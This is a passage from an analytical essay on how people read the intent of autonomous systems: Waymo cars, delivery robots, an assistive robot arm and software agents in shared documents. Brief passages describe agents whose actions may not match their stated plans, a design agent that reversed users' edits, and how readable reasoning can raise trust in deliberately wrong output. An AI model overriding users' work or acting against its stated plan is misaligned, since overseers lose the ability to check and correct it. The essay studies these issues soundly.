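The objection about trust is harder to assess. A pedestrian who has seen Waymos yield a hundred times may start stepping out with less margin. Human driving habits in a city change slowly, but a company can change every car in its fleet with one software update, and the cars look the same afterwards. Her habit is then out of date, and she has no way to know until a car surprises her. Schreiber guessed after one surprise that Waymo had made the programming more aggressive, so people may adapt quickly, but the risk is in that first encounter.

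Polls can't yet show whether trust has fallen. In Axios' *Poll* (2026), 58% of 400 likely voters in Denver had never ridden in an autonomous taxi and thought they were unlikely to, 32% thought they probably would, and 10% already had. The question was about riding, and Waymo had not opened to the public there, so the answers are weak evidence of how safe people feel crossing in front of an autonomous taxi.

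### Injury crashes

Waymo's figures do not show the higher crash rate one would expect if assertive driving were dangerous. In September 2026, the company published data on more than 270 million miles driven without a human driver, up to the end of June. It reported 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

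Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It compares them with figures for human drivers, which come from police records and estimates of miles driven in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts the human figures to reflect where its cars drive most in each city and to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

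| Crashes with an injury, to June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Secondary, after another crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

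Research published in journals or by outsiders mostly covers the earlier driving style. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues analysed 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 and found no crash type in which Waymo did significantly worse than human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) analysed data up to December 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They read the crash reports and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By that standard, Waymo had 64 crashes in 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Their judgements were subjective and they relied on Waymo's own mileage figures, but their method differs enough from Waymo's that the agreement is reassuring.

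The figures still put a limit on how much worse the new style could be. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles comes to about 182 crashes, and nearly four fifths of the miles, about 215 million, came after January 2025. Even if all 182 crashes had happened after that date, the rate would be 0.85 per million miles, which is 77% below the human average of 3.77. So by this measure, the change of style can't have made the cars as dangerous as the average driver, although it could have made them somewhat more dangerous than before.

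Some independent researchers are less convinced by the comparison. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, quotes Henry Liu of the University of Michigan, who objects that outsiders don't have the raw data and that Waymos have mostly driven on slower streets. Koopman notes that the cars travel empty about half the time in California, so fewer people are in them to be injured. That can't explain the low number of injured pedestrians. He also suggests that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major software update, since different software drove the earlier miles. Waymo replies that it publishes its crash and location data and tests every major update before release.

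Fatal crashes are too rare to settle the argument. When Zipper wrote, Waymos had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles and were not directly responsible for either. Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, agrees that the company has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about fatal crashes alone.

### What crash rates leave out

A low crash rate doesn't show that people understand the cars, because crash data don't include misunderstandings that end without a crash. Someone who misreads a Waymo usually steps back or brakes in time, and the car may stop faster than a human driver could.

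Suppose a Waymo misled somebody once every 100 miles, and one in 100,000 of these misunderstandings ended in an injury crash. Over 271 million miles, there would be about 2.7 million misunderstandings and 27 injury crashes. Waymo's total of about 182 could include all 27 and still be far below the 1,023 expected from human drivers. The example is invented, but it shows how much harder to read Waymo's driving could become before anyone noticed it in this table.

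Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if its car contributed. Police records don't list untouched vehicles either, so including these crashes would make the comparison unfair. But a misleading movement could cause such a crash, for example if a driver swerves to avoid a Waymo and hits someone else. To measure legibility, researchers would need to record how early other people respond to the cars and how often they have to brake hard or jump back.

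### Rear-end collisions

Rear-end crashes should be more informative than other types, because a driver may run into the car ahead if it brakes when he doesn't expect it.

Suppose one car is following another at 40 km/h and both brake equally hard. The gap shrinks by the distance the second driver covers before reacting, which is 11 metres if he expects to brake and reacts in one second, or 17 metres if he is surprised and takes one and a half. If he is following 14 metres behind, he stops in time when he expects to brake but crashes when he is surprised. If the front car instead brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, and the surprised driver then brakes at 5, the gap shrinks by less than 4 metres. Early, gentle braking therefore protects the driver behind as well as helping a pedestrian at the kerb.

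Front-to-rear crashes show the smallest improvement over human drivers in Waymo's data, and they make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. Much of this is arithmetic, because every two-car crash of this type has one car that hits and one that gets hit. If a fleet never ran into anyone, but other drivers ran into it as often as they run into each other, it would have 50% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, which is close to Waymo's 48%.

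Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos ran into the car ahead in two crashes, a rate 91% below that of human drivers, while other drivers ran into Waymos from behind in 13. Waymos were hit from behind at a rate 40% lower than human-driven cars, but with so few crashes the true figure could be anywhere from 65% lower to 3% higher. If the same 13-to-2 split applied to Waymo's 88 injury crashes, other drivers would have hit a Waymo from behind in about 76 of them, compared with roughly 85 expected.

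So there is no sign that drivers run into Waymos unusually often, but there may be little improvement over human-driven cars either. One explanation is that a car can't do much about an inattentive driver behind it. Another is that Waymos avoid some of the abrupt stops that human drivers make, but make others that the drivers behind them can't understand. Testing these explanations would require finding out why each Waymo was braking.

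The figures also do not show an effect of the new style. Between the Waymo releases for March and June 2026, the cars drove another 51 million miles and had 15 more front-to-rear injury crashes. Human drivers would have had about 30 over the same distance, so the reduction is about the same as before.

A crash in Denver shows how people can interpret the same stop differently. On 27 August 2026, an empty Waymo stopped at an intersection on West 8th Avenue, and a car stopped behind it. Another car then hit that car and pushed it into the Waymo. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) reports that both drivers claimed the Waymo had stopped suddenly for no apparent reason, and one saw nobody crossing. Waymo said the car was yielding to a pedestrian who was waiting at the kerb and then crossed safely. The police cited the driver of the rear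 car for following too closely and found no indication that the Waymo had caused the crash.

Colorado law requires drivers to yield to pedestrians at this intersection even though it has no marked crosswalk. If Waymo's account is right, the car did what Fowler had wanted in San Francisco. The pedestrian could see why it stopped, but the drivers behind may not have been able to see her, or may not have expected anyone to stop for someone standing at an unmarked crossing. The first of them did stop in time, so it was possible to respond to the braking.

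This crash would also be easy to miss in the statistics. Teoh and colleagues' figures for each role cover only two-vehicle crashes, and the police described the impact with the Waymo as a secondary crash. If the middle car had stopped just short of the Waymo, Waymo's comparison would not have included the crash.

### Close calls in 2026

The day after the Denver crash, a two-year-old girl fell while crossing Sanchez Street in San Francisco with her father, Ben Fisher. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. Fisher says a Waymo waiting at a stop sign began to move into the intersection just as his daughter stumbled. He rushed forward and put her stroller between her and the car, which stopped about 13 feet (4 metres) away. Waymo says its sensors had detected both of them and the car had stopped before he pushed the stroller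 in front of it.

The two accounts conflict over the order of events, but not over what Fisher could have known. At 10 km/h, a car covers 4 metres in 1.4 seconds, and with firm braking it can stop in less than half that distance. The car may not have been going to hit the girl, but her father had about a second to decide whether to trust it. He noticed its light signalling that it was yielding to pedestrians, but did not wait to find out whether it was. He had just seen the car move towards his child, which was stronger evidence than the light. Waymo maintains that the car operated safely, and says it is still working on how its cars communicate their movements.

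Other reports have less detail. A cyclist quoted in Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026) believes that a Waymo would have hit him if he had been less alert, but the article gives no reply from the company. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that reviewed records and videos of hundreds of incidents. Residents described close calls with schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users, and some cars allegedly failed to yield to pedestrians. Waymo replied that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. The residents and Waymo may both be right, since a collection of complaints can show what goes wrong without showing how often it happens.

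In September, a Waymo drove through a Denver farmers' market while vendors were setting up. According to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo vehicle drove through the South Pearl Street Farmers Market* (2026), the organisers said the car had driven around the barricades. A local television station reported instead that the barricades were open for vendors and that the car had followed a vendor past a "Road Closed" sign. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo said it was learning from the incident. If the station's account is correct, the car behaved much like a human driver, since people often take another vehicle's progress as a sign that the way is open. But a person would probably have noticed that the other driver was a vendor.

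### Who enforces the rules

The San Bruno officers who stopped the Waymo for its U-turn could not write a ticket, because California police had no way to cite a car without a driver. They spoke to an apologetic Waymo employee through the car's loudspeaker. Since 1 July 2026, the state's police have been able to cite the companies that operate driverless cars. A company that programs its cars to start early at crosswalks or roll through stop signs now risks an official record of that behavior.

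Citations only cover violations, though, so they don't apply when a car starts moving legally but alarms a pedestrian. Arizona legislators failed to pass a bill that would have required companies to report near misses. The rule is stricter around stopped school buses, where drivers must wait whatever they think the children will do. Waymo issued a voluntary recall in December 2025 after its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, suggested that a faulty software update might be responsible, but Waymo did not directly address that possibility.

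## What carries over to other AI agents that act among people

Most of the evidence so far comes from cars and from robots at a table or in a hallway. How far it applies to other machines depends on whether people can infer intent from what those machines do, which requires four things. People have to see an action early enough to respond, which pedestrians often can't do when a distant car brakes gently. They have to know which goals are plausible. Someone who doesn't know that a car may stop for a misplaced traffic cone will think it has stopped to let her cross. They also have to judge efficiency by the same standard the machine uses, unlike the five people who each expected HERB to reach in a different way. Finally, the machine has to act consistently, because people interpret its movements based on earlier ones.

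Delivery robots, jointly steered robot arms and software agents meet these conditions to very different degrees.

### Delivery robots on pavements

For *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (2024), Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti followed delivery robots through two English towns, Milton Keynes and Northampton, and recorded about 12 hours of video. Pelikan also spent a week observing robots in Tallinn, Estonia. The robots in the videos are knee-high, have six wheels and weigh about 35 kg.

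Some people helped the robots or pulled at their antennas, but most made room without comment. Two people walking side by side fell into single file and squeezed past a lamp post. A restaurant worker putting cones around an open basement door pulled in his trolley and waited for the robot to pass before placing the next cone.

A window cleaner also stopped work and made space for the robot. A person would probably have hurried through, but the robot seemed to slow down, perhaps because the gap was narrow. The cleaner said "hurry up" and gave it a little kick. Slowing down had made the robot look reluctant to accept a clear offer.

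In another recording, a robot braked so abruptly at some markings on the ground that its back wheels left the pavement, and a pedestrian behind it nearly tripped. The pedestrian had been matching the robot's speed and could see it clearly, but had no warning that it would stop because nothing in the street would have given a human walker a reason to.

In Seoul, people did even more of the adjusting. Cheon and Shin (2026), in *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, spent more than 120 hours in two districts where robots had been making deliveries for over a year. People stepped aside, slowed down or changed direction, and the robots rarely did the same. When a person was in the way, a robot sounded a horn or played a recorded request to let it pass, but it went around dogs, signs, boxes and other robots silently. Cheon and Shin call this pattern "robot privilege".

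In the game of chicken, the best reply to someone who always goes straight is to yield. A robot that always goes straight is easy to read, and a leaflet distributor in Seoul said of one, "That thing only goes straight. People go around." The people who understand the robot best may end up doing all the avoiding, so clear intent doesn't make an encounter fair. The horn doesn't help them much, because it signals people to make room without showing which side the robot will pass on.

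Pedestrians found it harder to see the robots in time in the busier of the two districts. Office workers there walked fast and seldom looked down, so near-collisions and last-minute swerves were frequent, Cheon and Shin report in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026). People who worked on the street had learned from experience what to expect. One driver moved a cart aside at lunchtime because two robots came through together then, and a security guard had worked out that the robots had trouble at corners.

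Neither team measured how often people made way, so their studies are better evidence of how people accommodate robots than of how many do. In Seoul, staff in ordinary clothes followed the robots and could adjust the robots' routes and speed, so operators may have caused some of the movements that passers-by took for the robots' own.

When people move aside, they also show the other party where to go, but a robot may not respond to that cue. One of the airport cleaning robots that Brown and colleagues filmed headed for the gap between the first and second people in a café queue. The two people moved apart to let it through, but the robot stopped, wiggled and turned its steering wheel both ways, then went around the queue instead. The third person had to get out of its way.

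### A robot arm with two drivers

People with limited use of their arms can steer a robot arm with a joystick while software predicts which object they want and helps them reach it. The software usually guides the arm along the shortest path. If a tissue and a cup are close together, the paths to them look much the same, so the user can't tell whether the prediction is correct and has to keep steering.

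*Legible Shared Autonomy* describes a system in which the arm's motion shows what the software believes the user wants. It scores each possible movement $a$ by

$$\mathcal L(a)=\log \pi(a\mid\theta^*)-\log\max_{\theta\neq\theta^*}\pi(a\mid\theta)$$

$\theta^*$ is the software's guess at the object she wants, and $\pi(a\mid\theta)$ is the probability that someone who wanted object $\theta$ would make that movement. The score is high when the movement is likely for someone who wants the tissue and unlikely for someone who wants anything else. Thirty times a second, the software picks the movement that best combines this score with progress towards the object. Unlike Dragan and Srinivasa's planner, it doesn't plan a whole path in advance, because the user may push the joystick at any moment.

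The software also takes more control as its confidence rises. The user has 60% of the control when the software's confidence is low. When the arm is close to the object, her share falls to 40% at a confidence of 0.8 and to 20% at full confidence. If she lets go of the joystick, the software takes over completely.

In the first experiment, 20 people steered a dot on a screen towards one of two targets that lay in almost the same direction. The program paused halfway and asked participants whether the robot had understood them and which target it had inferred. The researchers compared three settings, with 100 of these trials in each. The ratings in the table are on a ten-point scale and come from separate trials.

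| | Ordinary help | Medium legibility | High legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said the robot had understood them | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Named the target it had inferred | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| How intuitive it was | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| How well they collaborated | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

With ordinary help, people did little better than chance at naming the target. The high setting made the robot seem more intuitive than the medium one, but it didn't improve collaboration. Some people also found it too assertive.

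Fifteen people then used a real robot arm to reach for one of two small boxes 8 cm apart. Legible help raised their rating of how intuitive the robot was from 5.08 to 8.25 and reduced their joystick effort by 27%. The reach also took 12% longer, 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9.

This setting is close to ideal for showing intent through motion. The user watches from the start because she is steering, the arm moves at no more than 5 cm per second, and there are only two possible goals. The test is also easier than it looks because she knows which goal is correct. If she assumes the software has predicted that goal, she will name the right target whenever it has.

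Whether people notice a wrong guess sooner matters more, and the researchers did not directly test confident mistakes. The user also has the least control when the software makes such a mistake. Suppose the software has full confidence in the wrong object, the arm is close to that object, and the user pushes the joystick in the opposite direction. If she has 20% of the control and the software has 80%, the arm keeps moving towards the wrong object at 60% of full speed until her resistance lowers the software's confidence. The researchers also designed the division of control to show how confident the software is, but they didn't ask people how confident it seemed.

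### When the order of steps shows the goal

The order in which a software agent carries out its steps can show its goal, even though the agent has no path through space. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) gives the example of two people assembling a cabinet. If one of them first collects all the pieces of the frame, the other can see that she is going to build it and can start on the drawers instead.

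Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, extend Dragan and colleagues' idea to plans of this kind. For each possible goal, their model of the observer computes how well the steps so far fit an efficient plan:

$$R=\frac{\text{cost of the cheapest plan}}{\text{cost of the cheapest plan that includes the steps seen}}$$

$R$ is 1 if none of the steps would be wasted for that goal, and it is lower the more wasteful they would be. When all goals are equally likely beforehand, the observer gives each one a probability proportional to $e^{R/\tau}$. A small $\tau$ means the observer expects very little waste.

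Suppose an agent is preparing either a report or a set of slides in a folder it shares with a colleague. Both need the sales figures and a chart. The report also needs a summary page, and the slides need a title slide. Each goal takes three steps, in any order. The agent is in fact making the report, and $\tau$ is 0.1.

Copying the figures and drawing the chart fit both goals equally well, so the colleague learns nothing from them. The summary page is different. An agent that wrote one on the way to making slides would need four steps instead of three, so $R$ for the slides falls to 0.75. The probability of the report is then

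$$\frac{e^{1/0.1}}{e^{1/0.1}+e^{0.75/0.1}}=0.92$$

| Steps seen | Summary page last | Summary page first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.92 |

An AI agent can show its goal early by choosing which step of a task to do first. Changing the order adds no steps, whereas a robot arm usually has to make a detour to show its goal. The agent can't choose the order freely if the steps depend on each other. For example, if a summary describes a chart, the agent has to make the chart first.

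Persiani and Hellström tested their method on nine standard kinds of planning problem. A planning program generated up to 200 plans for each problem, and their method chose the most legible one. In the "campus" problems, the chosen plans scored 32% higher for legibility than the most efficient plans and were 10% longer. In the "logistics" problems, both the legibility score and the length tripled. In the block-stacking problems, the chosen plans were six times as long as the most efficient ones.

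Some of these plans raised their scores by repeating loops of actions, much as the reaching arm did by enlarging its detour, so their length also has to be limited. With a moderate penalty for length, the "logistics" plans scored 43% higher and were only 17% longer.

The researchers also simulated an observer who missed part of what the agent did. When 80% of the information was missing, the best "logistics" plans scored only 15% higher than the efficient ones. An agent therefore gains little by arranging its steps for the benefit of a colleague who sees only a few of them. No people took part in these tests, so the scores measure only what the simulated observer would infer.

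### Sharing a file or a screen with an agent

*Show Me Your Prompts!* (2026) points out that the AI tools in Google Docs and Overleaf don't show other writers when someone is using AI. Nothing in the document then distinguishes the generated text from the rest.

The closest evidence that people can read intent from a software agent's steps comes from a study of an agent in Figma, a design program. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built an agent that worked on the canvas one visible step at a time, with a small floating character showing where it was. All ten professional designers who tried it said they could anticipate its next steps. One said, "I just see it creating a button, and I know what's happening."

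Before the agent finished, five of them could tell that it had misunderstood the task. One of the five also saw the direction it was taking with one section of a web page and began looking for references for the next section, much as people in the tea experiment started their own part early.

But the agent couldn't read the designers' actions in return. It didn't distinguish their edits from its own and sometimes reversed theirs, so they stopped intervening. A second version tracked who had changed what. Twelve designers gave it 255 requests, and during 34% of these they worked on the canvas at the same time as the agent. Sometimes they made a change themselves to show the agent what they wanted, which is an implicit signal like a driver's early braking.

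The designers didn't watch the agent at all during about 30% of the requests. Many designers who didn't yet know what the agent could do watched it closely from start to finish. Neither study included an agent that hid its steps. The evidence that people anticipated the agent's actions comes from their own reports.

People who are busy with something else need a different kind of help. In *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people to do arithmetic while an agent filled in a spreadsheet on the same computer. They had instructed the agent to make two mistakes in every column. With ordinary chat messages, the spreadsheets averaged 2.5 errors. Adding a small window with short text summaries made little difference (2.3).

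The full Sidekick system added a coloured status display, pictures of the agent's screen, and spoken summaries with a replay of what the agent had done. It reduced the errors to 1.3, and people spent no more time checking on the agent. One participant said the plain text window, whose colour never changed, "made it seem everything was fine".

Sidekick relies on explicit signals. It pauses the agent for replays and after repeated failures but doesn't rearrange the agent's steps, so the experiment is evidence for better displays rather than more legible action. Because the experiment tested all the features together, it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

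An agent can also propose a change and wait. In *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents*, Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek (2025) put agents into a shared text editor that 14 teams (30 people) used for a week. The agents responded in comments that everyone could see. Co-writers can answer a proposal in a comment before it affects the text, instead of having to undo a finished edit.

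People differ in how much they want to see. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), most participants designing such agents changed what the agent displayed about its actions. Visible steps don't help everyone. The blind participants in *Are We There Yet?* (2026) wanted agents to explain the screen and the available options before acting, so they could decide whether to do the task themselves.

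The evidence for legible action by software agents is therefore thin. None of these experiments varied only the order or pace of the agent's steps while keeping the task and the result the same. The tea experiment made that comparison for robot motion, and it would be fairly easy to repeat with a software agent working in a shared folder.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Software usually acts too fast for people to watch. On the test track, people took about two seconds to respond to a light they had been told to expect. Suppose an agent is about to make 200 file changes, five of which can't be undone. Pausing for two seconds before each of those five would add ten seconds. Pausing before all 200 would add almost seven minutes, and few people would watch to the end.

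Software also has no body, and physical actions are informative partly because they take time and effort. A car that slows down loses time, and an arm that swings to the right has to come back. An extra step takes a software agent almost no time or effort, so an observer learns less from seeing one. In the observer model, this is like shrinking every cost. In the earlier example with two goals, the bent path gave the correct goal a probability of 0.76 at the halfway point. With all costs a tenth as large, that probability falls to 0.53. A body also shows people where an agent is working, as the floating character did in Figma.

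An agent's intent is also harder to read when it could have many goals. A car approaching a crossing will either yield or not, but a software agent that opens a contract may be about to summarise it, correct it, send it or delete it. If ten goals are equally likely and a step fits them all equally well, each goal still has a one in ten chance after the step. Persiani and Hellström's tests had four candidate goals, and the observer knew all of them.

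Software agents can make up for much of this by explaining themselves in words. People predicted the four-legged robot's next action far better from text or speech than from its body movements. A message such as "I'm going to delete three duplicate files" will usually be clearer than any ordering of steps. But writing it doesn't commit the agent to anything, so people also need to be able to check whether its actions match. Someone who reads that message and then sees the agent open the payroll folder has good reason to stop it.

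Language model researchers also use "legibility" to mean how easily a person can follow a model's written reasoning. Roboticists use the word to describe actions, and an agent can be legible in one sense without being legible in the other. It might explain its plan clearly but carry out the steps in an order that doesn't help a colleague infer its goal, or it might write notes that are impossible to follow even though every edit makes its goal obvious.

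Readable reasoning can also make people too confident in the result. Sidekick read the agent's reasoning aloud and showed its actions on the screen. One participant said that seeing how the agent reached its answers increased their confidence that the answers were real, although the agent had instructions to put two wrong scores in every column.
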